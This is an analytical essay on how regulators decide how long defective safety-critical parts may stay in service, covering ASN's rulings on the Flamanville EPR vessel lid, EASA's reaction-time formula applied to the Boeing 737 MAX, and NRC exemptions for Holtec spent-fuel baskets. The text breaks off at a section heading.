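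These figures come from Areva, the maker, but laboratories outside its group did most of the testing, and ASN inspected two Areva laboratories that did some of the rest. ASN also appointed outside inspectors to follow the programme, and IRSN made its own fracture calculations, which did not contradict Areva's. Because investigators had found irregularities at Creusot Forge, Areva had to repeat some of the original tests on the domes. This evidence was far better than the evidence for Thermo-Lag, where an outside laboratory signed reports that the manufacturer had written.

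In both cases, the weakest step is showing that the specimen represents the real part. Areva compared the domes' manufacturing records, surface carbon content and cooling rates during heat treatment, and found them consistent. But nobody could cut into the Flamanville lid to measure the carbon deeper down, which is why there is a 25 °C allowance.

### One fault, two treatments

In its December 2016 file, Areva concluded that both domes were fit for service and needed no extra inspections (IRSN, 2017). ASN agreed that the domes were fit for service but rejected the claim that they needed no extra inspections.

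In its October 2017 opinion, ASN reasoned that there would be no backup if the vessel broke. The claim that it cannot break depends on very strict standards for design, manufacture and in-service monitoring. Manufacture had fallen short and the margins had shrunk, so ASN wanted more monitoring to make sure that no cracks appeared later that the calculations had not covered.

EDF could inspect the bottom for cracks, and has to do so at each full requalification of the primary circuit, a periodic test of all the equipment that holds the reactor's hot pressurised water. The inspection must be able to find cracks perpendicular to the surface, in any direction, within 20 millimetres of either face of the steel. Nobody had established that such an inspection was technically feasible for the lid, where the control-rod mechanisms probably make the surfaces harder to reach. ASN (2017) concluded that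 EDF could use the lid only until 31 December 2024.

Inspectability is a good reason to treat the vessel's bottom and head differently. If EDF finds a crack in the bottom, ASN can reconsider its decision. If nobody can inspect a part, ASN has to keep relying on the original calculation, and it relies on it more the longer the part stays in use.

The choice of date is harder to defend on safety grounds alone. Aviation authorities calculate the time limit for some defects from a probability of failure, but ASN based this one on how long it would take to make a new lid, which was about seven years and meant one could be ready by the end of 2024. ASN considered it acceptable to go without inspections until then because it knew of no mechanism that could create a crack or make one grow quickly. That reasoning would justify six or eight years just as well as seven.

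The outcome was also convenient because ASN never had to decide what to do about a part that EDF could neither inspect nor replace. EDF could inspect the bottom of the vessel, though it could hardly replace it, and it could replace the lid, which it could not inspect.

In June 2017, after ASN's provisional ruling, EDF hoped to show that regular maintenance would make a new lid unnecessary, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay*. A proven inspection method would have removed ASN's main reason for limiting how long the existing lid could be used. But by autumn 2018, production of a replacement had begun, and EDF told ASN it had no comments on the draft authorisation.

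### The authorisation of October 2018

The 2017 document was only an opinion, so before the vessel could be used, Framatome needed a decision under Article 9 of a ministerial order of 30 December 2015 on nuclear pressure equipment. The article lets ASN authorise equipment that does not meet all the requirements if there is a "particular difficulty" and the request is duly justified. The justification must show that the risks are sufficiently prevented or limited. The maker must also work with the operator to analyse the possible consequences.

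Framatome applied for authorisation in July 2018. ASN's *Décision n° 2018-DC-0643 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 9 octobre 2018* (2018) found that the manufacturer had misjudged a well-known risk although techniques existed to avoid it. It nevertheless authorised the vessel, citing the "particular difficulty" that nobody could reasonably repair or replace the faulty parts, especially the bottom. The decision confirmed the inspections of the bottom and the 2024 limit for the lid. It also required EDF to age samples of carbon-rich steel artificially, to learn in advance how the material will behave at the end of the reactor's life. The first results are due before the second full requalification.

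Under this rule, a maker that delays its tests can end up with a stronger case for an exemption. Areva took so long to produce test results that the vessel was already in place by the time they were ready, which caused much of the difficulty. During the public consultation, the physicist Bernard Laponche (2018), in *Commentaire sur le projet de décision de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, accused Areva and EDF of about ten years of technical faults and concealment. ASN's finding supports the charge of technical fault but does not establish concealment. A maker's bad behaviour is a good reason to have others repeat the tests, as ASN did, but it is weak evidence of how tough the steel is.

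### Replacing the date with an event

When ASN set the 2024 limit, it expected the reactor to start in October 2019. By the spring of 2023, EDF expected to start it in the first quarter of 2024. The delay had cut the permitted period of use from about five years to less than one, although the lid itself had not changed. Framatome calculated that EDF would have to stop the reactor for an extra 130 days in the middle of its first fuel cycle. In December 2022, it asked for the limit to move to the first scheduled outage.

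ASN agreed on 16 May 2023. In the text of the 2018 decision it replaced the words "31 December 2024" with a reference to the outage in which the first full requalification takes place. The argument in ASN's *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 16 mai 2023* (2023) goes roughly as follows:

1. In 2018 ASN accepted about four years of use without inspections, because it knew of no mechanism that could quickly create or extend a crack.
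2. If EDF replaces the lid at the first scheduled outage, the lid will be in use for about 18 months.
3. Keeping the old date would add a shutdown and a restart, could interrupt the start-up tests and would expose workers to more radiation.
4. Replacing the lid after start-up costs an extra collective dose of about 200 person-millisieverts and turns the old lid into radioactive waste. The dose is similar to that of other large replacements, and a disposal route exists for the waste.
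5. Replacing it before start-up would delay the reactor by about a year.
6. The "particular difficulty" of 2018 therefore remains, and EDF may use the lid until the outage.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, which ASN did not re-examine in 2023. Framatome pointed out that its evidence was meant to cover the reactor's whole life, so a change of a few months did not affect it. That is consistent, but it also means that comparing 18 months with four years adds little. The lid would be safe for decades if the fracture analysis is right, and if the analysis contains a mistake, a shorter period reduces the exposure without making the lid safe.

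ASN's figure of four years may be an underestimate. The period from October 2019 to the end of 2024 is a little over five years, and Framatome counted five. By either count, the new period was shorter than the one ASN had accepted.

The forecast of 18 months was too low. EDF loaded the fuel on 8 May 2024 and shut the reactor down on 26 September 2026, more than 28 months later and almost 25 months after the first chain reaction on 3 September 2024. Both periods are well below four years, so the conclusion still holds, but people who read the draft in 2023 expected a replacement 15 to 18 months after commissioning.

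Months in service are a crude measure of the stress on the lid. The reactor had produced 9.9 terawatt-hours by September 2026, equal to about 260 days at full power, but the threat to the lid comes from temperature changes rather than energy output. Such changes are frequent during start-up. In 2025, EDF tested how the reactor behaved when it shut down from power, when the turbine tripped and when the plant lost all its outside electricity supplies. The fracture analysis covers such events, but one month of start-up tests may put more stress on a lid than several months of steady running.

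The third step is a convincing reason to wait for the scheduled outage rather than hold a special one a few months earlier. An extra shutdown and restart would have put the lid through two more large temperature changes, and workers would have had to open the reactor once more. But this does not count against replacing the lid before the reactor had ever run.

The fourth and fifth steps matter for that comparison, and they favour opposite choices. A person-millisievert is a unit of collective dose, so 200 workers who each receive 1 millisievert receive 200 person-millisieverts in total. The European limit for a radiation worker is 20 millisieverts a year, so the extra dose is modest if EDF spreads it over many people. Replacing the lid before start-up would have added no dose, and the old lid would have been scrap metal. Early replacement was better for radiation exposure, waste and steel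 quality, and the only reason ASN gave against it was the year's delay.

A year looks plausible and perhaps optimistic. As of March 2023, the new lid was due in October 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head*. That was at least six months after the planned start, and workers would then have to install the lid and ASN would have to approve the installation. EDF did not complete its application until March 2026, though it had little reason to hurry once the deadline had moved.

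ASN required EDF to reconsider replacing the lid before start-up if the project suffered another long delay. Fuel loading missed its target of the first quarter of 2024 by only about five weeks. But the first chain reaction came four months after loading, when the new lid was due to be almost finished under the 2023 schedule. Until then, the old lid was not radioactive from operation. With hindsight, the choice in 2023 was closer than it appeared from ASN's figures.

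### Which kind of deadline is better

A calendar date is easy to enforce because the operator cannot dispute whether it has passed. At Flamanville, however, the date did not reflect how much the lid had been used. Construction delays took up years of the permitted time while the lid sat on a cold, unfinished reactor and went through no thermal shocks.

A deadline tied to an event follows actual use more closely than a calendar date does. It also lets the operator combine the replacement with work it has to do anyway. However, the operator partly controls when the event happens, so it could delay the replacement. The operative sentence of the 2023 decision mentions only the outage, with no latest date or maximum number of operating hours.

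A separate rule prevented an indefinite extension. EDF had to begin the first full inspection within 30 months of loading the fuel, as Boursorama reported, which meant by early November 2026. It stopped the reactor about six weeks before that. Where no such rule exists, a regulator would do better to set the deadline as a specific event or a final date, whichever comes first.

### Objections and answers

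The public could comment on each of the three drafts. The first consultation, in 2017, drew more than 13,000 comments. ASN (2017) then clarified its opinion on the maker's method, the legal framework and the reliability of the data from Areva and EDF. The 2018 consultation drew more than 500 contributions, and ASN added explanations about the ageing tests and about whether replacing the lid was technically feasible. ASN kept the main conditions unchanged both times.

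In 2023 only 177 people and organisations commented, of whom 121 supported the draft, 43 opposed it and 13 took no clear position. ASN's *Consultation 2023.03.21* (2023) lists the objections without replying to them individually, although some of the draft's recitals in effect address them. ASN left the draft unchanged.

| Objection in 2023 | Comments | ASN's reasoning in the decision |
|---|---|---|
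| EDF should replace the lid before start-up | 25 | It would cost about a year; EDF must reconsider if there is another long delay |
| The old lid will become radioactive waste | 16 | The waste is short-lived, of low or intermediate activity, and has a disposal route |
| Workers will receive a radiation dose | 16 | About 200 person-millisieverts, similar to other large replacements |
| The lid and the bottom are badly made | 15 | The 2018 decision dealt with this through inspections of the bottom and a time limit for the lid |
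| The motive is purely financial | No count | No direct answer |
| EDF should do the cold tests with the new lid | No count | No direct answer |

It was unfair to call the decision purely financial, since avoiding a special outage has real safety benefits, but the objection about money still deserved an answer. ASN's only argument against the most popular demand, to replace the lid before the reactor started, was the delay, and delaying a finished power station by a year is mostly a matter of money and electricity supply. The law allows the regulator to consider these, so ASN could have said openly that it was accepting a small extra risk and a known radiation dose in return for a year of operation.

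### From start-up to replacement

ASN authorised the reactor's commissioning on 7 May 2024. EDF could load fuel, run tests and then operate the plant, but certain steps still needed ASN's approval. ASNR reports that it allowed EDF to go above 25 per cent of full power in April 2025 and above 80 per cent in December.

World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power* (2025) reports that the second permission came on a Friday and the reactor reached full power that Sunday, 14 December 2025. ASNR had reviewed the tests of the reactor core, inspected the plant and examined the incidents that EDF had reported. Although these checks on the whole reactor did not include the lid inspection that nobody knew how to do, they gave the regulator several chances to stop the startup before full power.

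In its report on 2025, ASNR judged that EDF had conducted the start-up tests well. It also counted a significant number of safety events, mainly because operating teams had not complied with the plant's operating specifications. These events do not suggest damage to the lid, but they are relevant because the fracture analysis assumes that temperature and pressure changes stay within the situations on Areva's list.

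The shutdown that began on 26 September 2026 should end in September 2027. It involves about 2,500 people and will cost several hundred million euros, mostly for work unrelated to the lid. EDF plans to keep the old lid on site for two years and then send it to a radioactive waste disposal centre in the Aube department.

This is also the first full requalification, so EDF now has to carry out the first in-service inspection of the bottom that ASN required in 2018. If the inspectors find no cracks, that will be the first in-service evidence from the bottom itself to support the decision to keep it. The old lid could provide better evidence, because laboratories could cut it up after its removal and measure the carbon and toughness directly, although the radioactivity would make this expensive. The results would show how well the three test domes represented the lid. They would also matter for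 the bottom, which depends on the same argument and is due to stay in service for decades.

### Fessenheim 2

The problem at Flamanville led to a search for excess carbon in other French reactors. A speaker at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, said that twelve were affected.

At Fessenheim 2, an old reactor in Alsace, ASN instead suspended the test certificate of a steam generator in 2016, and EDF could not run the reactor without it. A steam generator is a large vessel in which hot water from the reactor turns other water into steam for the turbine. Creusot Forge had departed from the approved method when it forged part of this one, and ASN had not known that when it approved the equipment. ASN restored the certificate in 2018, after reviewing new evidence about the steel, and the reactor started again.

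The technical question at Fessenheim was much the same as at Flamanville, namely whether the steel was tough enough even though the forge had not made it as planned. In both cases ASN eventually decided that it was. At Fessenheim, however, the part had been approved on the basis of an incomplete manufacturing file and was already in service, so ASN withdrew the approval first and examined the evidence afterwards. The Flamanville reactor was not yet operating, so Areva could spend two years testing steel while construction continued, and the wait cost EDF much less than an idle reactor would have.

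## How long a defective part may stay in service: calculating the deadline

ASN based its first deadline for the Flamanville lid on the time needed to make a new one. European aviation authorities have a formula for this kind of decision. It uses the probability that a defect will destroy an aircraft to calculate the reaction time, which is how long affected aircraft may fly, on average, before the defect is corrected. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the formula in GM 21.A.3B(d)(4), and the British guidance has the same numbers.

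The company that designed the aircraft normally does the first calculation. Within 30 days of notifying EASA of a possible unsafe condition, it should either send a risk assessment to justify continued flying until the repair or take immediate precautions while it refines the assessment. EASA can overrule the company on how long the repairs may take.

The deadline is easy to calculate, but the probability used in the calculation can be badly wrong, as it was when the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after a fatal crash in 2018.

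### From a target to a formula

EASA's target for large airliners is at most one catastrophe per 10 million flying hours from airworthiness causes, meaning faults in the aircraft itself. The risk is higher while a known defect awaits repair, so EASA had to decide how much higher it could be and for how long. If an aircraft spends a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk, its average risk over its whole life almost doubles (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9). EASA thought this might not be in the public interest, and limited the increase in average risk to one third of the design's basic risk. Three quarters of the target therefore covers the design, and one quarter is left for defects found later.

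The rest follows in four steps:

1. A typical aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life. At 1 in 10 million per hour, its lifetime probability of a catastrophe is 0.006.
2. A quarter of that, 0.0015, is the allowance for defects.
3. EASA expects up to ten correction campaigns in an aircraft's life, so each campaign gets 0.00015.
4. If a defect causes r catastrophes per flying hour, an aircraft uses up this allowance after T hours, when r × T = 0.00015.

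The reaction time is therefore

T = 0.00015 ÷ r

For a defect with r = 1 in 10 million, this gives 1,500 hours. EASA assumes that an airliner flies 3,000 hours a year, so 1,500 hours is six months. The other rows of its table follow in the same way:

| Catastrophes per flying hour due to the defect | Average reaction time, hours | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in 100 million | 3,750 | 15 months |
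| 5 in 100 million | 3,000 | 12 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 2 in 10 million | 750 | 3 months |
| 5 in 10 million | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 | Return to base |

In the formula, r is the risk that remains after interim precautions. The company must first consider every available precaution, such as inspections, crew drills or restrictions on routes. A precaution that halves r doubles the time available for the repair, so the company may be tempted to be optimistic about how well precautions work. EASA asks for "reasonably cautious assumptions" here.

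T is a theoretical maximum. EASA does not want companies to use the method to delay a repair that they could make sooner without high expense or disruption.

### Two further limits

The formula alone would let an aircraft fly for another 15 hours with a defect that carries a risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour. The aircraft's average lifetime risk would hardly change, but the passengers on those few flights would face a very high risk. EASA therefore allows no ordinary flight if r is above 2 in a million per hour. That limit is 20 times the target and twice EASA's estimate of the risk of a fatal accident from all causes, including pilot error, which is about 1 in a million per hour.

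Above the cut-off, the only alternative to grounding is a specially authorised flight back to base without passengers. At the cut-off, the formula gives 75 hours, or about nine days. Deadlines this short have been set before, for example for the Airbus A320 flight-control software in November 2025.

The other limit concerns the whole fleet. The expected probability of a catastrophe anywhere in the affected fleet during the campaign may not exceed 0.1. For N affected aircraft, that means

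N × r × T ≤ 0.1

If every aircraft uses its full allowance of 0.00015, the total reaches 0.1 at about 667 aircraft. Above that size, the fleet limit sets the deadline instead of the basic formula, and T falls as the fleet grows. With r = 1 in 10 million, 1,000 aircraft may fly for an average of 1,000 hours each before repair. For 6,000 aircraft, the limit is about 167 hours, or less than three weeks, compared with six months under the basic formula. If r is at the cut-off, those 6,000 aircraft get about eight hours each, roughly one day's flying, which is close to grounding them.

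A passenger's risk on a given flight is the same whether 60 or 6,000 aircraft have the fault, but the expected number of crashes rises with the size of the fleet. Without the fleet limit, a campaign on 6,000 aircraft could satisfy the formula with 0.9 expected crashes. Even the limit of 0.1 is high, because if EASA let ten large fleets reach it, and the estimates of r were right, it should expect one crash.

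### Which aircraft count, and what the deadline means

Suppose 20 aircraft in a fleet of 400 have a badly made part, and r for each of them is 2 in a million. These 20 may fly for nine days on average. Averaging the risk over all 400 aircraft would lower r to 1 in 10 million and allow six months, but EASA forbids this because the 380 sound aircraft don't reduce the risk to a passenger on one of the other 20.

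The calculation changes if nobody knows which 20 aircraft have the defective part. A passenger boarding any of the 400 then has a 1 in 20 chance of being on a faulty one, so the average of 1 in 10 million fairly describes the risk, and EASA permits its use. An airline that traces the faulty parts therefore cuts its deadline from six months to nine days for the aircraft it has identified. Tracing is still better for safety, and usually for the airline too, since it can leave the other 380 aircraft alone.

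T is the mean time to repair, so the last repair may come later than T. The expected number of crashes depends on the total hours that unrepaired aircraft fly, so an early repair on one aircraft makes up for a late one on another. If r is 1 in 10 million and workshops repair aircraft at a steady rate, they can take a year, because the average aircraft then waits six months. But if spare parts don't arrive until the end of the ninth month, the average wait is ten and a half months and the campaign exceeds the limit, even though it ends on the same day. An airworthiness directive needs a final date, so someone has to calculate it from the mean by predicting how fast the repairs will go.

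The aircraft that workshops repair last use up more than their share of the risk. In the steady example, the last aircraft uses twice its allowance. EASA accepts this because the cut-off still limits the risk on any single flight.

### How firm the numbers are

The formula is less exact than it looks. EASA only suggests that an increase of one third would probably be acceptable, and it gives no details of the investigation behind the figure of ten campaigns. If an aircraft went through 20 campaigns and used the full allowance each time, the extra risk would be double what EASA intended. The allowance also covers only the time after discovery, so it leaves out any years the aircraft flew with the defect undiscovered.

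The deadline also depends on the assumed life of the aircraft. Undated slides published by AEC, the Spanish quality association, apply the same rule to a life of 30,000 hours, which lowers the allowance per campaign to 0.000075 and halves every reaction time. Passengers can therefore be exposed to a defect for longer on an aircraft with a longer life, which is odd but follows from budgeting the risk over the aircraft's life.

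The slides also note that the formula assumes a constant failure rate. This suits random failures, such as those of an electronic component that is as likely to fail today as next year, but not parts that wear out. The slides give the example of an engine part whose failures follow a Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can rise with age. With the parameters in the slides (a shape of 2.9 and a characteristic life of 470 hours), a part that has run for 400 hours is about 14 times as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has run for 100. A deadline based on a single average rate gives old parts too much time and new ones too little, so each part's deadline should depend on its age, with the oldest parts replaced first.

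Despite these weaknesses, the formula is useful because anyone who uses it to set a deadline must state r. If a company asks for a year, EASA can work out that the company is claiming a risk of no more than 5 in 100 million per hour, and can ask for the evidence.

### The 737 MAX after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The model had been in airline service for 17 months.

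Part of the cause was flight-control software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System. It pushed the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high. The original design relied on one sensor at a time, so a falsely high reading made MCAS lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The pilots could correct this with a switch, but MCAS acted again five seconds after they released it. Several of these movements unbalanced the aircraft so much that the crew could not hold the nose up with the control column alone.

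The FAA received the first analysis of the flight recorder on 4 November (FAA 2020, summary). It made a preliminary risk assessment the next day and decided that it had to act urgently. On 7 November it issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a crew drill in EASA's terms. The FAA called the directive an interim action and told Boeing to address the software.

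The FAA had some reason to trust the drill. On the flight just before the crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and that crew switched off the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no prior warning could work out the problem and deal with it. But two crews had met the fault on that aircraft, and one had crashed. The safe landing showed that a crew could recover, but a single flight was too little evidence to estimate how many crews would.

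### A forecast of 15 crashes

The FAA's method for such decisions is the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Analysts estimate how often the fault will occur, how often it will lead to an accident and how many people will die. From these they calculate the risk to the whole fleet if nobody corrects the fault, and the risk on an individual aircraft. If the results exceed the FAA's guidelines, the agency calculates how quickly a correction is needed to bring the risk back within them. A Corrective Action Review Board of FAA specialists then discusses the figures and the proposed action.

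The European formula converts a rate directly into a deadline, while TARAM first forecasts the damage if the fault remains. TARAM also counts people on the ground. For the 737 MAX, the analysts added five bystander deaths for every 100 on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an analysis that the FAA prepared on 3 December 2018 and its Seattle review board saw on 11 December. With the emergency directive in force but without new software, the FAA forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life. It expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA expected the software by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime.

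The FAA said in its defence that it had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive, and nobody there proposed to leave the software unchanged for 30 years. The relevant risk for the decision was therefore the risk in the eight months before the new software was due, rather than the shocking long-term forecast that the committee emphasised. The forecast implies that this short-term risk was small. If about 370 aircraft flew 2,000 hours each in that time, the chance of another crash was less than 3 per cent.

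### What the European rule would have allowed

The forecast can be turned into a rate. If each of 4,800 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet flies 432 million hours. Fifteen crashes in that time are about 3.5 per 100 million hours. The European formula then gives

T = 0.00015 ÷ 0.000000035 ≈ 4,300 hours

or about 17 months. With a life of 45 years, the rate would be about 2.3 per 100 million hours and the reaction time more than two years. The fleet limit would not have shortened either figure, since airlines had only 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. EASA's rule would therefore have accepted the FAA's plan to wait until July.

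On 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. At the forecast rate, the chance of a crash somewhere in the fleet in those four months was about 1 per cent, so a wrong forecast was a much better explanation than bad luck.

The actual crashes give a very different rate. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing delivered nearly 150 of the 387 aircraft between the two crashes, so airlines had about 240 at the time of the first. Assuming the fleet grew steadily from zero after May 2017 and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet had flown about 510,000 hours before the Lion Air crash. One crash in 510,000 hours is almost 2 per million hours, EASA's cut-off for grounding. At that rate, the formula gives a deadline of 76 hours. If crashes had continued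 at that rate until July, the FAA should have expected one or two more.

By the time of the Ethiopian crash, the fleet had flown roughly 850,000 hours. Two crashes in that time is a rate of 2.4 per million hours, about 70 times the forecast rate. This is above the cut-off, so no ordinary flight would have been allowed.

A crash rate estimated from one crash is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent range runs from about 1 in 20 million hours to 1 in 90,000, so in November 2018 the accident record alone was compatible with both a reaction time of a year and immediate grounding. After the second crash the range was narrower. Its lowest rate, about 1 in 3.5 million hours, would have allowed nine weeks, but the aircraft had by then been flying under the directive for four months.

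### One pilot in a hundred

With so little data from accidents, the forecast depended on an assumption about people. The analysts assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. If they multiplied this share by the frequency of the fault, as seems likely, the forecast implies a false activation about once in 290,000 flying hours. Other assumptions about pilots then give the following results:

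| Share of crews that fail to recover | Crashes per million hours | Reaction time under the European rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 0.035 | 17 months |
| 1 in 10 | 0.35 | 7 weeks |
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 | 10 days |
| 2 in 3 | 2.3 | None: above the cut-off |

In 850,000 hours, a fault with that frequency should have occurred about three times. At least three flights encountered it, two by Lion Air and one by Ethiopian Airlines, and two of the three crashed. The sample is tiny, and the Lion Air flights shared one faulty sensor, but these figures suggest that the FAA's estimate of the fault's frequency was about right and that almost all of the error was in its estimate of how often pilots would fail to handle the fault.

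Boeing had evidence against the assumption before the first crash. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance suggests that pilots should recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had told the FAA or its customers.

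Airline pilots were also in a worse position than the test pilot because Boeing had kept MCAS out of their manuals. At a meeting with the American Airlines pilots' union in November 2018, a Boeing representative argued that the software did not depend on a single component because the trained pilot was part of the system. The union objected that the Lion Air pilots had not known MCAS was on the aircraft.

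The directive told crews what to do, so the FAA could reasonably expect them to perform better afterwards. But the FAA had no measurement of how much better, and a faulty sensor produced several other confusing effects in the cockpit at the same time as it moved the stabiliser. Simulator trials with ordinary airline crews would have been a more cautious basis for the figure than one successful flight.

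EASA's guidance on unsafe conditions states that experience may disprove the assumptions behind an approval, including the assumption that the crew can apply procedures correctly. It also states that an aircraft can be unsafe even if it complies with every requirement. Both points applied to MCAS. In early 2019 the FAA reviewed its approval of the system and found no breach of FAA regulations by Boeing.

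### When to ground the fleet

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX only once it had evidence of a possible link between the Ethiopian and Lion Air crashes. On 11 March it received satellite data about the Ethiopian flight path, which it compared with the Lion Air recording. On 13 March physical evidence from the site indicated that the aircraft had been in a configuration that would have armed MCAS, and the FAA then issued an emergency order grounding the fleet.

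EASA's cut-off is a limit on risk, and the risk can exceed it before anyone has proved a cause. After a second crash of a new model in similar circumstances, the probability of a shared fault was already high. Waiting for a cause still has some logic, because the Ethiopian crash would have added nothing to the evidence against MCAS if a bomb or a bird strike had caused it. The three days also carried far less risk than the four months before them, and the decision in late 2018 was more important.

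At a hearing in December 2019, the FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, said the agency had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it decided to let the aircraft keep flying. He later wrote that the agency had known that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. The House committee saw a contradiction. Its report was written by the Democratic majority's staff in harsh language, but the documents support it on this point. The FAA had identified the mechanism within days. Investigators might still have found other contributing causes, but these would not have made MCAS safe.

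The committee could not establish which FAA leaders had seen the forecast of a crash every two years, and the agency did not answer when asked. Ali Bahrami, its most senior safety official, said he was unfamiliar with the details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off", which was hard to reconcile with the forecast.

The expected date for the new software was also wrong. In November 2018 a Boeing representative hoped it would be ready in about six weeks. The FAA estimated July 2019 but approved the changes in November 2020, two years after the directive. Even a 17-month deadline, based on the FAA's forecast, would have passed by then. Much of the delay came from a wider review after the second crash, so the original, smaller change might have been ready sooner. Still, a deadline that depends on a replacement needs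 a plan in case the replacement is late.

The new software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and leaves the crew enough control to recover. The trouble had come from assuming that the crew would respond quickly, so the FAA also required that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

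### The National Academies' criticisms of TARAM

In 2020 Congress ordered a review of TARAM by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), the resulting report, found gaps in the guidance on using TARAM's results to make decisions, including how to account for uncertainty.

The most relevant criticism for the 737 MAX is that TARAM produces very precise probabilities even though subjective judgements replace data, as The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* explains. This precision makes a forecast of 15 crashes look like a measurement. If the analysts had given the board's members a range based on different assumptions about pilots, they would have seen that the answer could be anything from more than a year of flying to immediate grounding.

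The review made 13 recommendations, with timetables of 6 to 18 months, according to Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems*. It also criticised TARAM's lack of public visibility, since the only published national guidance was a handbook. *Independent review urges updates to FAA risk reports* mentions a call for better systematic risk modelling. The National Academies wanted the FAA to convene an advisory committee with industry within six months to develop regulatory guidance.

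They also suggested that TARAM could use data from the safety assessments that makers do for certification. This would save work and give better figures for many components, but it probably would not have helped with MCAS. Boeing had identified false data from a single sensor as a possible failure, but relied on engineering judgement instead of analysing it. Boeing then changed MCAS during flight testing without repeating the assessment. An analyst who used figures from that assessment would have carried its mistakes into the decision about whether the aircraft could keep flying. After a crash, analysts should recheck the assumptions behind the approval before using them to calculate a deadline.

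In a brief response in June 2022, the FAA thanked the Academies, welcomed outside scrutiny and said it was carefully reviewing the report. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, urged the agency to carry out the recommendations "without delay".

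## Exemptions, waivers and the reversal of an earlier approval

A deadline applies to everyone who has the defective component, while an exemption releases one named party, possibly permanently, from a rule that stays in force. ASN combined the two for the Flamanville lid by letting Framatome depart from the pressure equipment rules for a limited time. The NRC's 2024 exemptions for certain spent-fuel containers had no end date. They let power companies keep fuel in containers of a design the agency had never approved, and fill more of them.

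Exemptions are useful when a rule is sound in general but fits one case badly. But if enough parties get exemptions, the rule has changed without anyone deciding to change it.

### The legal tests

For reactors, the test is in 10 CFR 50.12. The NRC may grant an exemption if the law allows it, if it creates no undue risk to public health and safety, and if it is consistent with national defence and security. At least one of six special circumstances must also exist:

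- The rule conflicts with another NRC requirement.
- Applying the rule would not serve its purpose, or is not necessary to achieve it.
- Compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or far more than similar plants have to pay.
- The exemption would bring a safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
- The relief is temporary and the operator has tried in good faith to comply.
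- There is some other important circumstance that the NRC did not consider when it wrote the rule, and an exemption would be in the public interest.

The test for spent fuel, in 10 CFR 72.7, is less strict. The exemption must be lawful, must not endanger life, property or national security, and must be "otherwise in the public interest". The applicant does not have to show special circumstances, so an operator's scheduling problems can count if the NRC agrees that solving them is in the public interest.

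### A new basket for spent fuel

Once spent fuel has cooled under water for some years, it can go into dry storage. Workers lower the fuel assemblies into a steel canister, drain it, weld it shut and put it inside a thick cask of steel and concrete. A honeycomb basket in the canister keeps the assemblies apart and absorbs neutrons, which prevents a chain reaction.

Holtec International, a New Jersey company, designs and makes HI-STORM casks. It used to weld the outer corners of the basket, but welding shrinks the metal and distorts the corner cells, as Holtec explained in a presentation to the NRC. In 2020 and 2021 it therefore changed four of its baskets. Bolted shims, long pieces of aluminium alloy between the basket and the canister wall, now hold the panels together.

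Holtec made the change under 10 CFR 72.48, which allows some design changes without the NRC's prior approval. One condition is that the company keeps using the method of evaluation in its safety report, meaning the calculation that showed the original design to be safe. It may alter part of the method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and it may use a different method only if the NRC has approved it for that purpose. This condition is sensible because if the design and the calculation both changed, a reviewer could not tell from a good result alone whether the new design was better.

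The calculation at issue concerned a cask tipping over. Engineers call this accident "non-mechanistic" because they assume the fall without asking what could cause it. Holtec uses a computer simulation of the impact to check whether the basket keeps its shape.

Inspectors noticed the new basket during a routine visit to Holtec's factory in December 2022 and asked for the paperwork. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report 07201014/2022-201, Holtec International* (2023) lists nine changes to the calculations. For example:

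- The old computer model included the welds. The new one tied the shims to the panels at the bolt holes and left out the bolts.
- The old design required the shims to stay below the stress at which they bend permanently. For one basket, Holtec now compared the stress with the breaking point instead.
- Holtec used a newer version of its software without checking that it gave comparable results.
- Holtec concluded that the part of the basket around the fuel would not deform permanently, although its own figures showed small permanent deformations there.

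Holtec had not considered the combined effect of these changes or shown that the results were conservative or essentially the same. According to the NRC, all four evaluations contained a boilerplate claim that the methods had not changed. Some of the changes may be harmless, and a newer version of a program is often better than the old one.

### From a procedural violation to a doubtful basket

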